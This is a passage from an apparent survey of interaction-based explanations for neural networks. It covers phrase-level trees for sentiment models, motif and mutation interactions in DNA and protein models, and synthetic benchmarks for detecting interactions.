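The first network's hidden unit is active only when both features are present. The second network's hidden unit is active only when x₂ is present and x₁ is missing, and it cancels the effect of x₂. Both networks have exactly one AND interaction, of size 1, so the explanation is as sparse as possible and transfers perfectly between them. However, it does not show whether a network detects the pair or a missing feature.

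Finding how a network computes an interaction requires changing its internal parts. If a group of hidden units produces the interaction between "not" and "bad", disabling those units should remove that interaction and leave unrelated ones mostly intact. Masking words in the input can show which interaction to look for, but not which units produce it.

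## How are interactions turned into phrase-level explanations of text?

Hierarchical explanations present interactions as a tree, with words at the bottom, phrases and clauses above them, and the whole sentence at the top. The tree is easier to relate to the sentence than a long list of interacting word pairs. Every node has a score, so a reader can look for where the model's prediction forms or changes sign. For "not bad", the tree would show two negative words under a positive phrase.

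Building a tree requires a way to score any phrase and a rule for choosing which phrases to include. A 20-word sentence contains 210 runs of consecutive words, but a tree that joins two pieces at a time has only 39 nodes.

### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, a method for scoring phrases in LSTMs, which are networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. At every step, the method splits the hidden state into β, the part that comes from the phrase alone, and γ, the part that involves at least one word outside it. After the last word, β passes through the output layer and becomes the phrase's score.

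Sums are easy to split, because each term belongs to one side or the other. But LSTMs also multiply signals together, which creates cross terms. Leaving out constants,

(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂.

Only β₁β₂ stays with the phrase. For a curved function σ, such as the tanh used in LSTMs, the method averages the effect of β with γ absent and with γ present:

β′ = ½[σ(β) − σ(0)] + ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)].

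This is the Shapley value of β in a game with two players, β and γ.

In a restaurant review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Four earlier methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also tested the methods on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. They chose long phrases whose label was the opposite of the whole review's. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well the scores separate positive from negative phrases, contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and the next best method 0.61.

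Murdoch and colleagues measured the interaction in a negated phrase by subtracting the scores of the negation and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The results clearly separated positive negations, such as "isn't a bad film", from negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting".

### Building a tree from the bottom up

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to other kinds of network and added a clustering procedure. The procedure starts from the highest-scoring words, tries adding one neighbouring word to each, and ranks the longer phrases by how much the added word changed the score.

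They illustrate it with "not very good". Suppose that "not" scores −1 on its own, "very" 0 and "good" +2. With invented scores for the phrases, the tree grows like this:

| Phrase | Score | Change from the added word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good | +2 | |
| very good | +3 | +1 |
| not very good | −2 | −5 |

The sign changes at the last step, so the negative verdict comes from negating "very good".

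Singh and colleagues call the change in score an interaction, but that change also includes the added word's own effect. Of the −5, −1 is the effect of "not" alone and −4 is its interaction with "very good". A word with a large effect of its own can therefore join a phrase early without interacting with it.

Trees like this can help locate a mistake. For one review that an LSTM wrongly rated positive, the tree contained a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a longer negative phrase about the film being ordinary. The model had classified both phrases correctly and went wrong only in combining them.

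### Scoring a phrase outside its sentence

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that these scores depend on the words around the phrase, because the formula for β′ contains γ. If σ is a ReLU and β = 2, β′ is 1.5 when γ = −1 but 1 when γ = −3. The version by Singh and colleagues avoids this by using σ(β) for ReLUs, but it divides each layer's constants between the phrase and the rest in proportion to their size, so the context still affects the score. Jin and colleagues argue that measuring what two phrases gain by combining first requires a score for each that excludes the other's influence.

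Their solution, sampling and occlusion, replaces the words near the phrase with words drawn from a language model, and measures how much the output changes when the phrase is masked. The score is the average over K sampled contexts c:

φ(p) = (1/K) Σ [s(c with p) − s(c with p masked)],

where s is the model's output. They used 20 samples and replaced the ten words nearest the phrase.

In the running example, masking "bad" in "not bad" lowers the output by 2, which would make "bad" look like a positive word. If only one of the 20 sampled contexts contains "not" and the others are neutral, the average effect is (19 × (−2) + 2)/20 = −1.8, close to the word's effect on its own.

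The resulting score describes a phrase's usual effect on the model's prediction, which may differ from its effect in a particular sentence. Jin and colleagues accept this and describe the method as a global explanation used locally. The higher nodes of the tree have to show how the sentence changes the phrase's usual effect.

BERT's phrase scores correlated with the treebank's human labels at 0.66 using sampling and occlusion, 0.37 using the method of Singh and colleagues, and 0.31 using the original contextual decomposition. For an LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone worked almost as well as sampling (0.559 compared with 0.565), but for BERT it reached only 0.49.

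### Dividing a sentence from the top down

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, which works in the opposite direction. It splits the sentence where the interaction between the two sides is weakest, then splits the pieces in the same way until only single words remain. It measures the interaction with the Shapley interaction index, treating each piece as one feature and considering only neighbouring pieces as context. It scores each piece by how confident the model is in its predicted class when given only that piece.

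The earlier invented model for "not very bad, fun" gives the whole review a score of 4. There are three places to make the first cut:

| Cut | Left side alone | Right side alone | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not / very bad, fun | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| not very / bad, fun | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| not very bad / fun | +1 | +3 | 0 |

HEDGE therefore separates "fun" first. Within "not very bad", the interaction is 5 if the cut comes after "not" and 4 if it comes after "very", so the second cut separates "bad". The last one splits "not very". The complete tree is:

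- not very bad, fun: +4
  - not very bad: +1
    - not very: −1
      - not: −1
      - very: 0
    - bad: −2
  - fun: +3

Two negative pieces combine into a positive phrase, which "fun" then reinforces. But the tree groups "not" with "very", whereas English grammar would group "very" with "bad". *LS-Tree* (2019) avoids such phrases by taking the tree from a grammatical parser and measuring the interactions between sibling phrases. This makes the phrases easy to read, but the model may combine the words differently.

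Chen and colleagues also tried a bottom-up version of HEDGE. In "a waste of good performance", it joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while the top-down version found the phrase "waste of good" partway through. According to them, the approximated interactions have larger errors at the bottom of the tree because the sentence is in many pieces there, and each early mistake affects the later merges.

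Under its published formula, HEDGE splits text at the cut with the lowest interaction, not the one closest to zero. In a negative review, "bad" and "awful" partly duplicate each other, so their interaction lowers the score for the negative class. HEDGE would then separate these two words before separating unrelated words.

Words that are far apart cause another problem. *PE* (2024) points out that HEDGE ignores interactions between words that are not next to each other, and that a 2023 successor without this restriction is slow. For example, SPEX found an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and two occurrences of "trolley", which a tree of consecutive words could include only as one very long phrase.

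### Group total or interaction effect?

The trees above show group totals, but a tree can also label each phrase with its interaction effect, as *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) does. In the earlier examples, "not bad" has a total of +1 and an interaction effect of +4, while "bad" and "awful" together have a total of −3 and an interaction effect of +1.

Tsang and colleagues prefer group totals because the sign of an interaction effect can mislead readers, as it does for "bad" and "awful". Their method, ArchAttribute, scores a set S by its total, v(S) − v(∅). The sets ArchDetect finds do not overlap, so their totals add up to the change in output if the detection is correct.

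The nodes of a tree do overlap, since every phrase contains its own words, so their totals do not add up in this way. But if the baseline output is zero, a reader can use a complete tree to find the interaction between any two sibling pieces, by subtracting their totals from the total of the phrase they form. In the tree above, "not very bad" has a total of +1 and its two pieces have −1 and −2, so their interaction is +4.

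The choice between showing a phrase's total score and showing its interaction matters more when an explanation includes only a few phrases. A total of +1 for "not bad" hides the fact that "not" reverses "bad", and an interaction of +4 exaggerates how positive the phrase is. Statisticians have faced a similar question in regression. Tsang and colleagues' survey describes John Nelder's 1977 principle of marginality, which holds that one should not consider an interaction separately from the main effects of its variables. Following that principle here would mean showing the total, the interaction and the scores of the parts together.

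### What the phrase-label test measures

In 2020, Tsang and colleagues compared ArchAttribute with other methods by repeating the test against human phrase labels with a BERT model trained on the treebank.

| Method | What it reports for a phrase | Correlation with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ArchAttribute | total, with the rest masked | 0.836 |
| Sampling and occlusion | total, in sampled contexts | 0.794 |
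| Integrated Gradients | sum of the word scores | 0.737 |
| Masking the phrase | fall in output | 0.639 |
| Shapley-Taylor | interaction effect | 0.286 |
| Integrated Hessians | interaction effect | 0.128 |
| Shapley interaction index | interaction effect | −0.018 |

The labels record how positive or negative a phrase such as "not bad" sounds as a whole, which corresponds to a total rather than to the difference between the phrase and its words. An index could measure every interaction in BERT perfectly and still do badly on this test, because the interaction between redundant words has the opposite sign to the label. Integrated Gradients, which does not measure interactions, scored far higher than the three indices that do.

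The comparison was uneven in other ways. It used only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, so different methods could be judged on different phrases, although Tsang and colleagues report similar results for other cutoffs. They also tested some methods only on pairs of words, because those methods cannot handle large groups.

Agreement with people is a poor test of whether an explanation describes the model accurately. Chen and colleagues found an LSTM that missed the phrase "not a bad" and rated a positive review as negative because of the word "bad". An accurate explanation of that model should disagree with the human label. The results in the table are therefore good evidence that readers will find totals natural, but they don't show that interaction indices measure interactions badly.

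### Idioms and syntax

Phrase trees assume that models combine words roughly as language does. Singhvi and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia passages of up to 50 tokens. For a pair of tokens, they took the model's next-word (or missing-word) predictions with neither token masked, with each masked alone, and with both masked, then combined the four sets as in a discrete derivative. They measured the length of the resulting vector relative to the original output, which gives the strength of an interaction but not its direction.

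Distance had the largest effect on interaction strength. In both GPT-2 and BERT, interactions weakened steadily as the two tokens moved further apart or further from the word being predicted, so all other comparisons used pairs with the same distances. The distance effect also supports HEDGE's use of neighbouring pieces as context.

Syntactic distance is the number of grammatical links between two words. For example, an adjective is one link away from its noun, even if other words come between them. Among word pairs equally far apart in the text, every statistically significant correlation between syntactic distance and interaction strength was negative, so words with a closer grammatical connection interacted more. The correlations were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, particularly for words far apart in the text. Singhvi and colleagues required at least 50 pairs for each syntactic distance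 they included. They present the correlation strengths mainly as heat maps and don't give an overall figure.

The result for idioms is less stable. In BERT, tokens from the same idiom or other fixed expression interacted more than average at all distances, most clearly when the model was predicting a nearby word. In GPT-2, they did so only at longer distances. The 2023 abstract *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution* had described the effect as weaker in BERT-like models than in GPT-like ones, so the comparison seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

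Tokens that belong together do not always interact strongly. In a multilingual model related to BERT, pieces of the same word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens in English, German and Turkish. This is probably because the model can predict a missing piece from the rest of the word, so masking it removes little information. A tree built only from interaction strength might therefore split a word before it splits a phrase.

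### Do phrase trees help people?

The early user studies were small and tested different things. Singh and colleagues showed 11 graduate students explanations of two sentiment models and asked which model was more accurate. One was 85.8% accurate, and the other was a copy with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy to 79.8%. The students did better with trees of phrase scores than with Integrated Gradients or simple masking, but not significantly better than with contextual decomposition scores for single words, so the phrase scores may have added little for this task.

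Trees did better when the students ranked explanations by how much each one made them trust the model, placing significantly higher than all three alternatives. In a similar test by Jin and colleagues, people ranked trees made with sampling and occlusion above those made with the method of Singh and colleagues. But these rankings are ambiguous, because people may prefer an explanation that matches their own reading of the sentence, and such an explanation could hide a model's mistakes.

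Chen and colleagues instead asked nine people to guess the model's prediction from the most important phrase, limited to five words, in each of 100 film reviews. For an LSTM, the guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time when the phrase came from HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with the method of Singh and colleagues. For BERT, the most accurate of the three models in the study, HEDGE's rate was lower, at 75%. People saw only one phrase, not the tree, so the study tests HEDGE's scores more than its hierarchy.

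None of these studies asked people to predict how the model would respond to an edited sentence. That would test a tree more directly, since a tree is meant to show what happens when words combine.

### Recent work on language models

Recent methods for language models mostly choose larger units of text instead of building a full tree from words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that lets users group words into segments and then scores those segments. Participants in a user study found its explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. Like the rankings of trust, this result reflects people's opinions of the explanations rather than what they learned from them.

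*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences as features, which makes explanations of long inputs shorter. Each sentence's score includes the interactions among its words but does not show them separately, so a reader could see that a sentence mattered without learning that the reason was the word "not".

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still groups tokens into phrases, but uses attention weights, which control how much information a transformer passes from one token to another. It takes the weights from the attention head it identifies as most important and treats them as the strengths of links between tokens. A clustering algorithm then finds groups of tokens with many strong links to each other and few to tokens outside the group. This avoids running the model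 on thousands of masked inputs. However, attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that strengthens another from one that reverses it. A large weight also does not show that the combined effect of two tokens differs from the sum of their separate effects. Testing whether the tokens in a group interact would still require masking parts of the group.

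## What have interaction explanations shown about DNA and protein models?

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one recognises a motif, a short pattern of bases such as TGAGTCA. Binding also depends on the order, spacing and orientation of motifs, known as motif syntax. For example, two factors may help each other bind only when their motifs are close together. Attributions for single bases can highlight both motifs without showing whether the effect of one depends on the other.

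For mutations, geneticists call this kind of dependence epistasis. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* defines it as a change at one site having an effect that depends on what is present at other sites. The usual measure is a discrete derivative, often on a log scale. *Data-driven protease engineering by DNA-recording and epistasis-aware machine learning* computes it for an enzyme as

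ε = ln Wᵢⱼ − ln Wᵢ − ln Wⱼ,

where Wᵢⱼ is the activity of the double mutant and Wᵢ and Wⱼ are those of the single mutants, all relative to the original enzyme. The fourth term drops out because the original has an activity of 1, and ln 1 = 0. If each mutation halves the activity and the two together leave a quarter of it, ε is zero.

Biological sequences have an advantage over text with masked words because researchers can make a mutated DNA molecule, measure what it does, and so check whether an interaction in a network also exists in cells.

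### Deep Feature Interaction Maps

A sequence of 1,000 bases has about half a million pairs of positions, and each pair allows nine double mutations. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, avoid testing every pair by reusing an attribution method. Their Deep Feature Interaction Maps start with the attributions of all the bases, mutate one base s, and compute the attributions again. The interaction score of another base t is

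FIS(t | s) = C(t) − C′(t),

where C(t) and C′(t) are its attributions before and after the mutation. One backward pass gives the attributions of every base, so the number of passes grows with the number of bases and not with the number of pairs. To score whole motifs, the method replaces one motif with average base frequencies and adds up the changes across the other.

If C(t) were the drop in output from masking t, the score would equal the discrete derivative with all other bases present. Greenside and colleagues compute C(t) with DeepLIFT or gradients, so their score only approximates that derivative. The score can also change depending on which of the two bases is mutated. A discrete derivative of a single output is always symmetric, so this difference comes from the attribution method and does not show that one base controls the other.

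In a network trained on binding data from blood cells, interactions between motifs for the factors GATA1 and TAL1, which are known to bind together, were strongest when the motifs were within 20 bases of each other. Some strong interactions spanned about 70 bases. A separate study of natural genetic variants had found that changes to GATA1 motifs affected TAL1 binding at distances of up to 75 bases, which supports a biological explanation for the longer-range interactions.

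The result for the yeast factor Cbf1 has weaker support. The network predicted binding strength from the ten bases around a fixed core motif, and the maps showed a strong interaction between a T just before the core and an A just after it. An earlier analysis had found the same interaction by fitting a linear model with pair terms to the same network. Because both analyses explain the same network, their agreement is good evidence about the network but adds little about the protein.

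### Global importance analysis

An interaction in one sequence may depend on other patterns that happen to be nearby. Global importance analysis, from Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, averages these out by inserting a pattern into many random sequences:

I(A) = (1/N) Σ [f(xₙ with A) − f(xₙ)].

Here f is the network's prediction and x₁ to x_N are the random sequences. To test whether patterns A and B interact, one inserts them together and computes I(A and B) − I(A) − I(B), the average discrete derivative over those sequences.

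Koo and colleagues applied the method to ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind to RNA. For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted one, two and three copies of the motif UGCAUG into 1,000 synthetic sequences. Predicted binding rose almost linearly with the number of copies, so the copies barely interacted. But two copies had a smaller effect when they were very close together, as one would expect if the bound proteins blocked each other. The network was trained on log-transformed binding scores, so the effects add up only on the log scale. On the original scale, each extra copy would add more than the last.

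Another protein, VTS1, binds to its motif mainly when the motif is in the loop of a hairpin, a structure that forms when RNA folds back and pairs with itself. ResidualBind predicted stronger binding when the motif was in the loop of a designed hairpin than when it was in the paired stem. ResidualBind received only the sequence as input, so it had learned an interaction between the motif and the bases that determine the fold.

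The method also found that G and C bases near one end of the RNA raised the predicted binding in nearly all the experiments. Koo and colleagues do not know the cause but note that several steps in the laboratory procedure could produce this pattern. The networks use the pattern, but it may be an artefact of the measurements and unrelated to how the proteins bind in cells.

The predicted effects of changes to the RBFOX1 motif correlated significantly with separate laboratory measurements of binding strength (p = 0.0015). These were all single-base changes, so the result supports the motif itself but not the predictions about several copies of it.

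### BPNet and the spacing of motifs

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained a network called BPNet on the binding of four transcription factors in mouse embryonic stem cells. BPNet takes 1,000 bases as input and predicts how much of each factor binds at every position. Because it makes a prediction for every position, they could measure how a motif for one factor affects the binding of another at an individual site.

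They inserted motif A into random sequences and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, h_A. They then added motif B at a distance d and measured the height at the same position again, after correcting for any signal that spilled over from B. The effect of B on binding at A is

h_AB(d) / h_A,

where a ratio of 1 means no effect. The main results were:

| Motif added | Binding measured | Predicted effect |
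| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanog | Nanog at another Nanog motif | strong increase at short distances, with a repeating pattern |
| Sox2 | Nanog | increase, strongest within 35 bases, with a similar pattern |
| Nanog | Sox2 | none |
| Oct4-Sox2 | Sox2, Nanog and, more weakly, Klf4 | increase at distances of up to about 150 bases |
| Sox2, Nanog or Klf4 | Oct4 | little or none |

The attributions around Nanog motifs repeated about every 10.5 bases, roughly one turn of the DNA helix, so motifs at this spacing lie on the same side of the molecule. Avsec and colleagues suggest that the bound proteins may touch each other, or that Nanog may bind more readily to the exposed side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome (the protein spool that packages DNA). BPNet's predictions fit both explanations.

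The repeating pattern also appears in the measured binding data and in the distances between Nanog motifs in the genome, which is good evidence that it is not just an artifact of the network. *MEPP* used a different kind of binding data and a correlation-based method, and found a spacing of about 10 bases between Sox2 and Nanog motifs. *A direct physical interaction between Nanog and Sox2* showed that the two proteins, when purified, can bind directly to each other.

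A common spacing between motifs doesn't by itself show that the spacing matters. Avsec and colleagues examined the most frequent 1% of distances between motifs and found that 83% came from remnants of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. The motifs kept the same spacing because they were copied together.

Researchers tested BPNet's predictions by using CRISPR gene editing to change two bases in either a Sox2 motif or a Nanog motif in one region of the genome. Breaking the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 binding there and reduced binding at the nearby Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged but reduced Nanog binding at surrounding positions. BPNet had predicted all these results, including the one-way effect between the two factors.

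The experiment did not include cells with both mutations, which a discrete derivative normally requires. But breaking the Nanog motif alone eliminated binding at the Nanog site, and breaking the Sox2 motif too cannot push binding below zero. The Sox2 mutation can therefore lower binding at that site only when the Nanog motif is intact, which is an interaction on the original scale. Testing for an interaction on a log scale would still require measuring the double mutant. The test covers only one region, so it does not show how often the predictions are right.

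Researchers have since extended this approach to other factors and to much longer sequences. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* used BPNet to find combinations of motifs that affect the binding of factors in the Hippo signalling pathway. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* introduced CREME, which alters whole regulatory elements in the input of Enformer, a network that takes 393,216 bases at once. CREME identified elements that raise or lower predicted gene expression, and interactions between them.

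### Interactions created by a saturating curve

A DNA site cannot be more than fully occupied, and an instrument cannot report more than its maximum reading. Limits like these can make mutations interact even if they never affect each other directly. This is called global epistasis. In the form given by *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, the output is

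F(s) = g(Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where sᵢ describes the sequence at site i and hᵢ is that site's effect on a hidden additive score. The curve g turns the score into the output. Interactions that remain after allowing for the curve are called specific epistasis, and may come from direct contact between two parts of a protein, for example.

Suppose that g is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and that two mutations each subtract 2 from the score. The interaction then depends on where the sequence starts on the curve:

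| Starting score | No mutation | Either mutation | Both mutations | Apparent interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | +0.28 |

The same two mutations can appear to make each other worse, act independently or partly duplicate each other, even though their effects on the hidden score always add up. This is the effect of output scale described earlier, but here the scale is unknown and has to be estimated from the data. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* notes that a curve relating the hidden score to the measured output can also produce interactions among three or more mutations.

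Global epistasis does not explain all the high-order epistasis in real data. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, reanalyzed seven datasets in which other researchers had reported high-order epistasis. Five had a nonlinear scale, but all seven still showed statistically significant high-order epistasis after Sailer and Harms corrected for the nonlinearity.

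### Fitting the curve with SQUID

Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, apply this idea to neural networks. Their method, SQUID, makes 100,000 copies of a DNA sequence, each with about 10% of its bases mutated at random, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a surrogate with three parts. The first is a hidden score with a term for each base and, if the user wants interactions, a term for each pair:

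φ = θ₀ + Σ θ_{l:c} x_{l:c} + Σ θ_{l:c, l′:c′} x_{l:c} x_{l′:c′}.

Here x_{l:c} is 1 if position l contains base c and 0 otherwise, and the last sum runs over pairs of different positions. The second part is a flexible curve, ŷ = g(φ), built from 50 S-shaped functions. The third part describes how widely the network's outputs scatter around the curve, and this spread can vary along the curve. SQUID fits all three parts together, so the pair terms only have to account for what the curve cannot.

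The curve made a large difference for AP-1, a factor that binds to the motif TGAGTCA. Almost any two mutations in this motif reduced the network's prediction to near its background level, so further mutations had little effect. For a typical sequence, an additive surrogate had an R² of 0.58 without the curve and 0.86 with it.

Seitz and colleagues then fitted pair terms to 50 sequences that each contained two AP-1 sites. On average, important mutations within one site had positive interactions (the AND pattern described earlier), because a single mutation is enough to stop binding and a second does no further harm. Mutations in different sites had negative interactions (the OR pattern), because either site can partly replace the other.

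One sequence contained three AP-1 sites. The surrogate with the curve gave some pairs of sites positive interactions and others negative ones, while the linear surrogate gave all three pairs positive interactions of similar size. Breaking one site removed most of the predicted activity, so breaking a second made little difference. The linear surrogate could represent this levelling off only by adding a positive interaction to every pair.

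SQUID also found that the interaction between Nanog and Sox2 motifs in BPNet rises and falls with the turns of the helix. However, the interaction was negative, whereas Avsec and colleagues described the factors as cooperating. Both results can be true because they measure different things. The ratio h_AB/h_A is above 1 whenever the Sox2 motif increases binding at the Nanog site. SQUID's interaction is negative if the two motifs together add less to the hidden score than the sum of their separate effects. SQUID also used a summary of the whole binding profile as its output rather than the height of one peak.

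The division between global and specific epistasis is partly a modelling choice. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* points out that either kind can be rewritten as the other. If every sequence has a different hidden score, a flexible enough curve can assign each one any output, so the model needs no pair terms. Requiring the curve always to rise limits this freedom, because a rising curve cannot remove an interaction in which a mutation helps in one context and harms in another.

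Pair terms also limit the length of the input. For 100 bases, the formula has 400 single-base terms and 79,200 pair terms, and Seitz and colleagues had difficulty fitting longer sequences. Their comparison with laboratory data used the additive surrogate, which predicts the effects of single mutations. Across 15 disease-related regions, its scores for Enformer had an average correlation of 0.48 with measured effects, compared with 0.45 for mutating each base in the network's input. This small improvement supports using the curve, but the comparison does not test the interactions.

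*MoCHI* fits the same kind of model directly to experimental data, estimating the curve and the pair interactions together from measurements of 3,072 versions of a human gene segment. Unlike SQUID's interactions, which describe a network, MoCHI's therefore describe the measured molecules.

### Interactions in protein language models

A protein language model learns from large collections of protein sequences, usually by filling in hidden amino acids. Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024), in *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, looked for interactions in one such model, ESM-2. Ten sites with 20 possible amino acids each give about 10¹³ sequences, and scoring them all would have taken their computers more than 3,000 years.

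They first allowed only one substitution at each site. This left 1,024 sequences for ten sites, few enough to calculate every Fourier coefficient. They repeated this for 228 combinations of sites and substitutions in three proteins. For each combination, they averaged the orders of the interactions, weighted by the squares of their coefficients. The average was about 1.1 for the tumour suppressor TP53, so ESM-2 scored its mutations almost additively. It was about 1.8 for green fluorescent protein and GB1, where pairs and triples mattered much more.

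Tsui and Aghazadeh then allowed all 20 amino acids at two sets of ten sites in GB1 and used a sparse Fourier search similar to SPEX. Using about 7 million model runs, the search recovered coefficients that predicted ESM-2's scores with R² values of 0.72 and 0.66. But single-site effects made up 99% of the recovered variance in one set and 92% in the other, and the search found no interactions among more than two sites. In the smaller problem, interactions among three or more sites had accounted for 3% and 10% of the variance at these sites, so the search had missed them. Tsui and Aghazadeh leave open how many of the interactions are biologically relevant.

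*Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) also found mostly low-order interactions when it applied SPEX to predicted changes in protein stability and to scores from the language model ProtGPT2. Relatively few Fourier coefficients reproduced both with high R², and low-order terms accounted for most of the variance. As in the earlier tests of SPEX, the search covered only small groups, here of at most five sites.

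*SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (2024) makes such searches more useful for large datasets by estimating a model's Fourier coefficients once, then converting them into Shapley values and interactions for each new sequence with almost no extra computation. The paper applies this method to models of protein fitness, DNA repair and the guide RNAs that direct CRISPR to its target.

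### Comparisons with measured mutants

The most direct test of a predicted interaction is to measure the original sequence, both single mutants and the double mutant. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) made this kind of comparison for proteins, separating predicted and measured effects by the number of sites involved. Neural networks recovered measured single-site effects and pair interactions much better than a linear model. They were less accurate for triples and worse still for groups of four, where the results also varied more between training runs. Inputs designed to represent interactions did not significantly improve the results for these larger groups.

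Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT-FMIB*, asked whether ESM-2 loses information about larger interactions as it processes a protein. They used measurements of GB1 with different amino acids at four sites, and estimated how closely each layer's internal activity matched the measured interactions. In the first run, the match in the final layer was 96% to 97% of its peak for single sites and pairs, 91% for triples, and 81% for all four sites together.

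They then repeated the analysis with the same code, data and random seeds, and the average gap between low and high orders shrank from 10.7 percentage points to 1.7. Other reasonable ways of evaluating the second run gave gaps of 1.1 points in the same direction and 1.5 points in the opposite direction. They concluded that they had no robust evidence that ESM-2 selectively loses information about larger interactions. The first result may have come from the estimation method rather than from ESM-2.

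*Evolutionary Constraints Improve Protein Large Language Model Predictions for Protein Stability* accounted for global epistasis when testing a predictor called D2Deep on mutations in TP53. D2Deep's scores for double mutants were consistently lower than the sum of the single-mutant scores, even for pairs with no known interaction, so the researchers used such pairs, matched by distance, as the baseline. Of 12 double mutants previously identified as epistatic, 10 exceeded the baseline by more than their matched controls did (p = 0.002). This suggests that D2Deep captures some real epistasis, but the test is small and does not compare the sizes of predicted and measured interactions.

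Success in designing proteins is less direct evidence. *Enhancing prediction accuracy for enzyme activity engineering through sequence co-evolution* used a model of paired sites to choose double mutations, and 76% of its predictions of higher enzyme activity were correct in the laboratory, compared with 30% for a model that considered sites separately. This shows that the pair model is useful for design, but a double mutant can be more active because each mutation helps on its own. Showing an interaction would require comparing the double mutant with both single mutants.

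A 300-base stretch of regulatory DNA has more than 400,000 possible double mutations, too many to measure in the experiments in *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers*. The researchers instead grouped mutations that disrupted the same binding site and measured interactions between sites. They divided the observed effect of disrupting two sites by the effect expected if the separate effects multiplied. Comparing a network with these measurements would require disrupting the same sites in its input and calculating the same ratio.

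## How well do the methods recover interactions that are known?

Nobody has a complete list of the interactions in a large language model to check a method's results against. Researchers therefore write a function with interactions they choose. They then apply the method to the function itself, or to a model trained on data generated from it, and see whether the method ranks the chosen interactions first.

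The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true interaction ranks above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. When true interactions are rare, a method can have a high AUC and still rank many false pairs above them. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a method with an AUC of 0.99 would rank about 5,000 false pairs above each true one, on average.

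### Ten functions of ten features

The best-known suite comes from the 2017 paper on Neural Interaction Detection. Tsang and colleagues wrote ten functions, each with ten features, that mix pairs with larger groups. The eighth, for example, is

x₁x₂ + 2^(x₃ + x₅ + x₆) + 2^(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₇) + sin(x₇ sin(x₈ + x₉)) + arccos(0.9x₁₀).

They counted every pair inside a larger group as a true interaction, so 12 of the 45 pairs are true interactions here. For each function they generated 30,000 rows of data, trained on a third of them, and ranked the pairs with several methods. Additive Groves, the strongest earlier method, compares a tree ensemble that can use an interaction with one that cannot.

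| Method | Average AUC, ten functions | Fifth function | Sixth function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Two-way analysis of variance | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| H-statistic | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, plain network | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, separate networks for main effects | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

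The two versions of Neural Interaction Detection tie only because of the sixth function, where the separate networks absorbed a real interaction. Without that function, the averages are 0.92 and 0.94. The scores also slightly overstate how well the method performs, because Tsang and colleagues used these same ten functions to choose its rule for measuring a group's strength. They compared six rules and chose the one that takes the smallest weight in the group.

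The fifth function contains the term x₈x₉x₁₀, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. By the statistical definition, all three pairs of these features interact. But the H-statistic for each pair averages over the third feature, whose mean is zero, so the result is zero. Functional ANOVA also gives these pairs zero, and the suite counts these zeros as mistakes.

Eight of the function's 45 feature pairs count as true interactions, and the H-statistic can detect five of them. If it ranked those five first and the other three at random, its AUC would be 5/8 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 0.81. The measured AUC was 0.80, so nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from how true pairs were defined. No definition of the true pairs within a three-way term suits every method.

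### Removing an interaction and retraining

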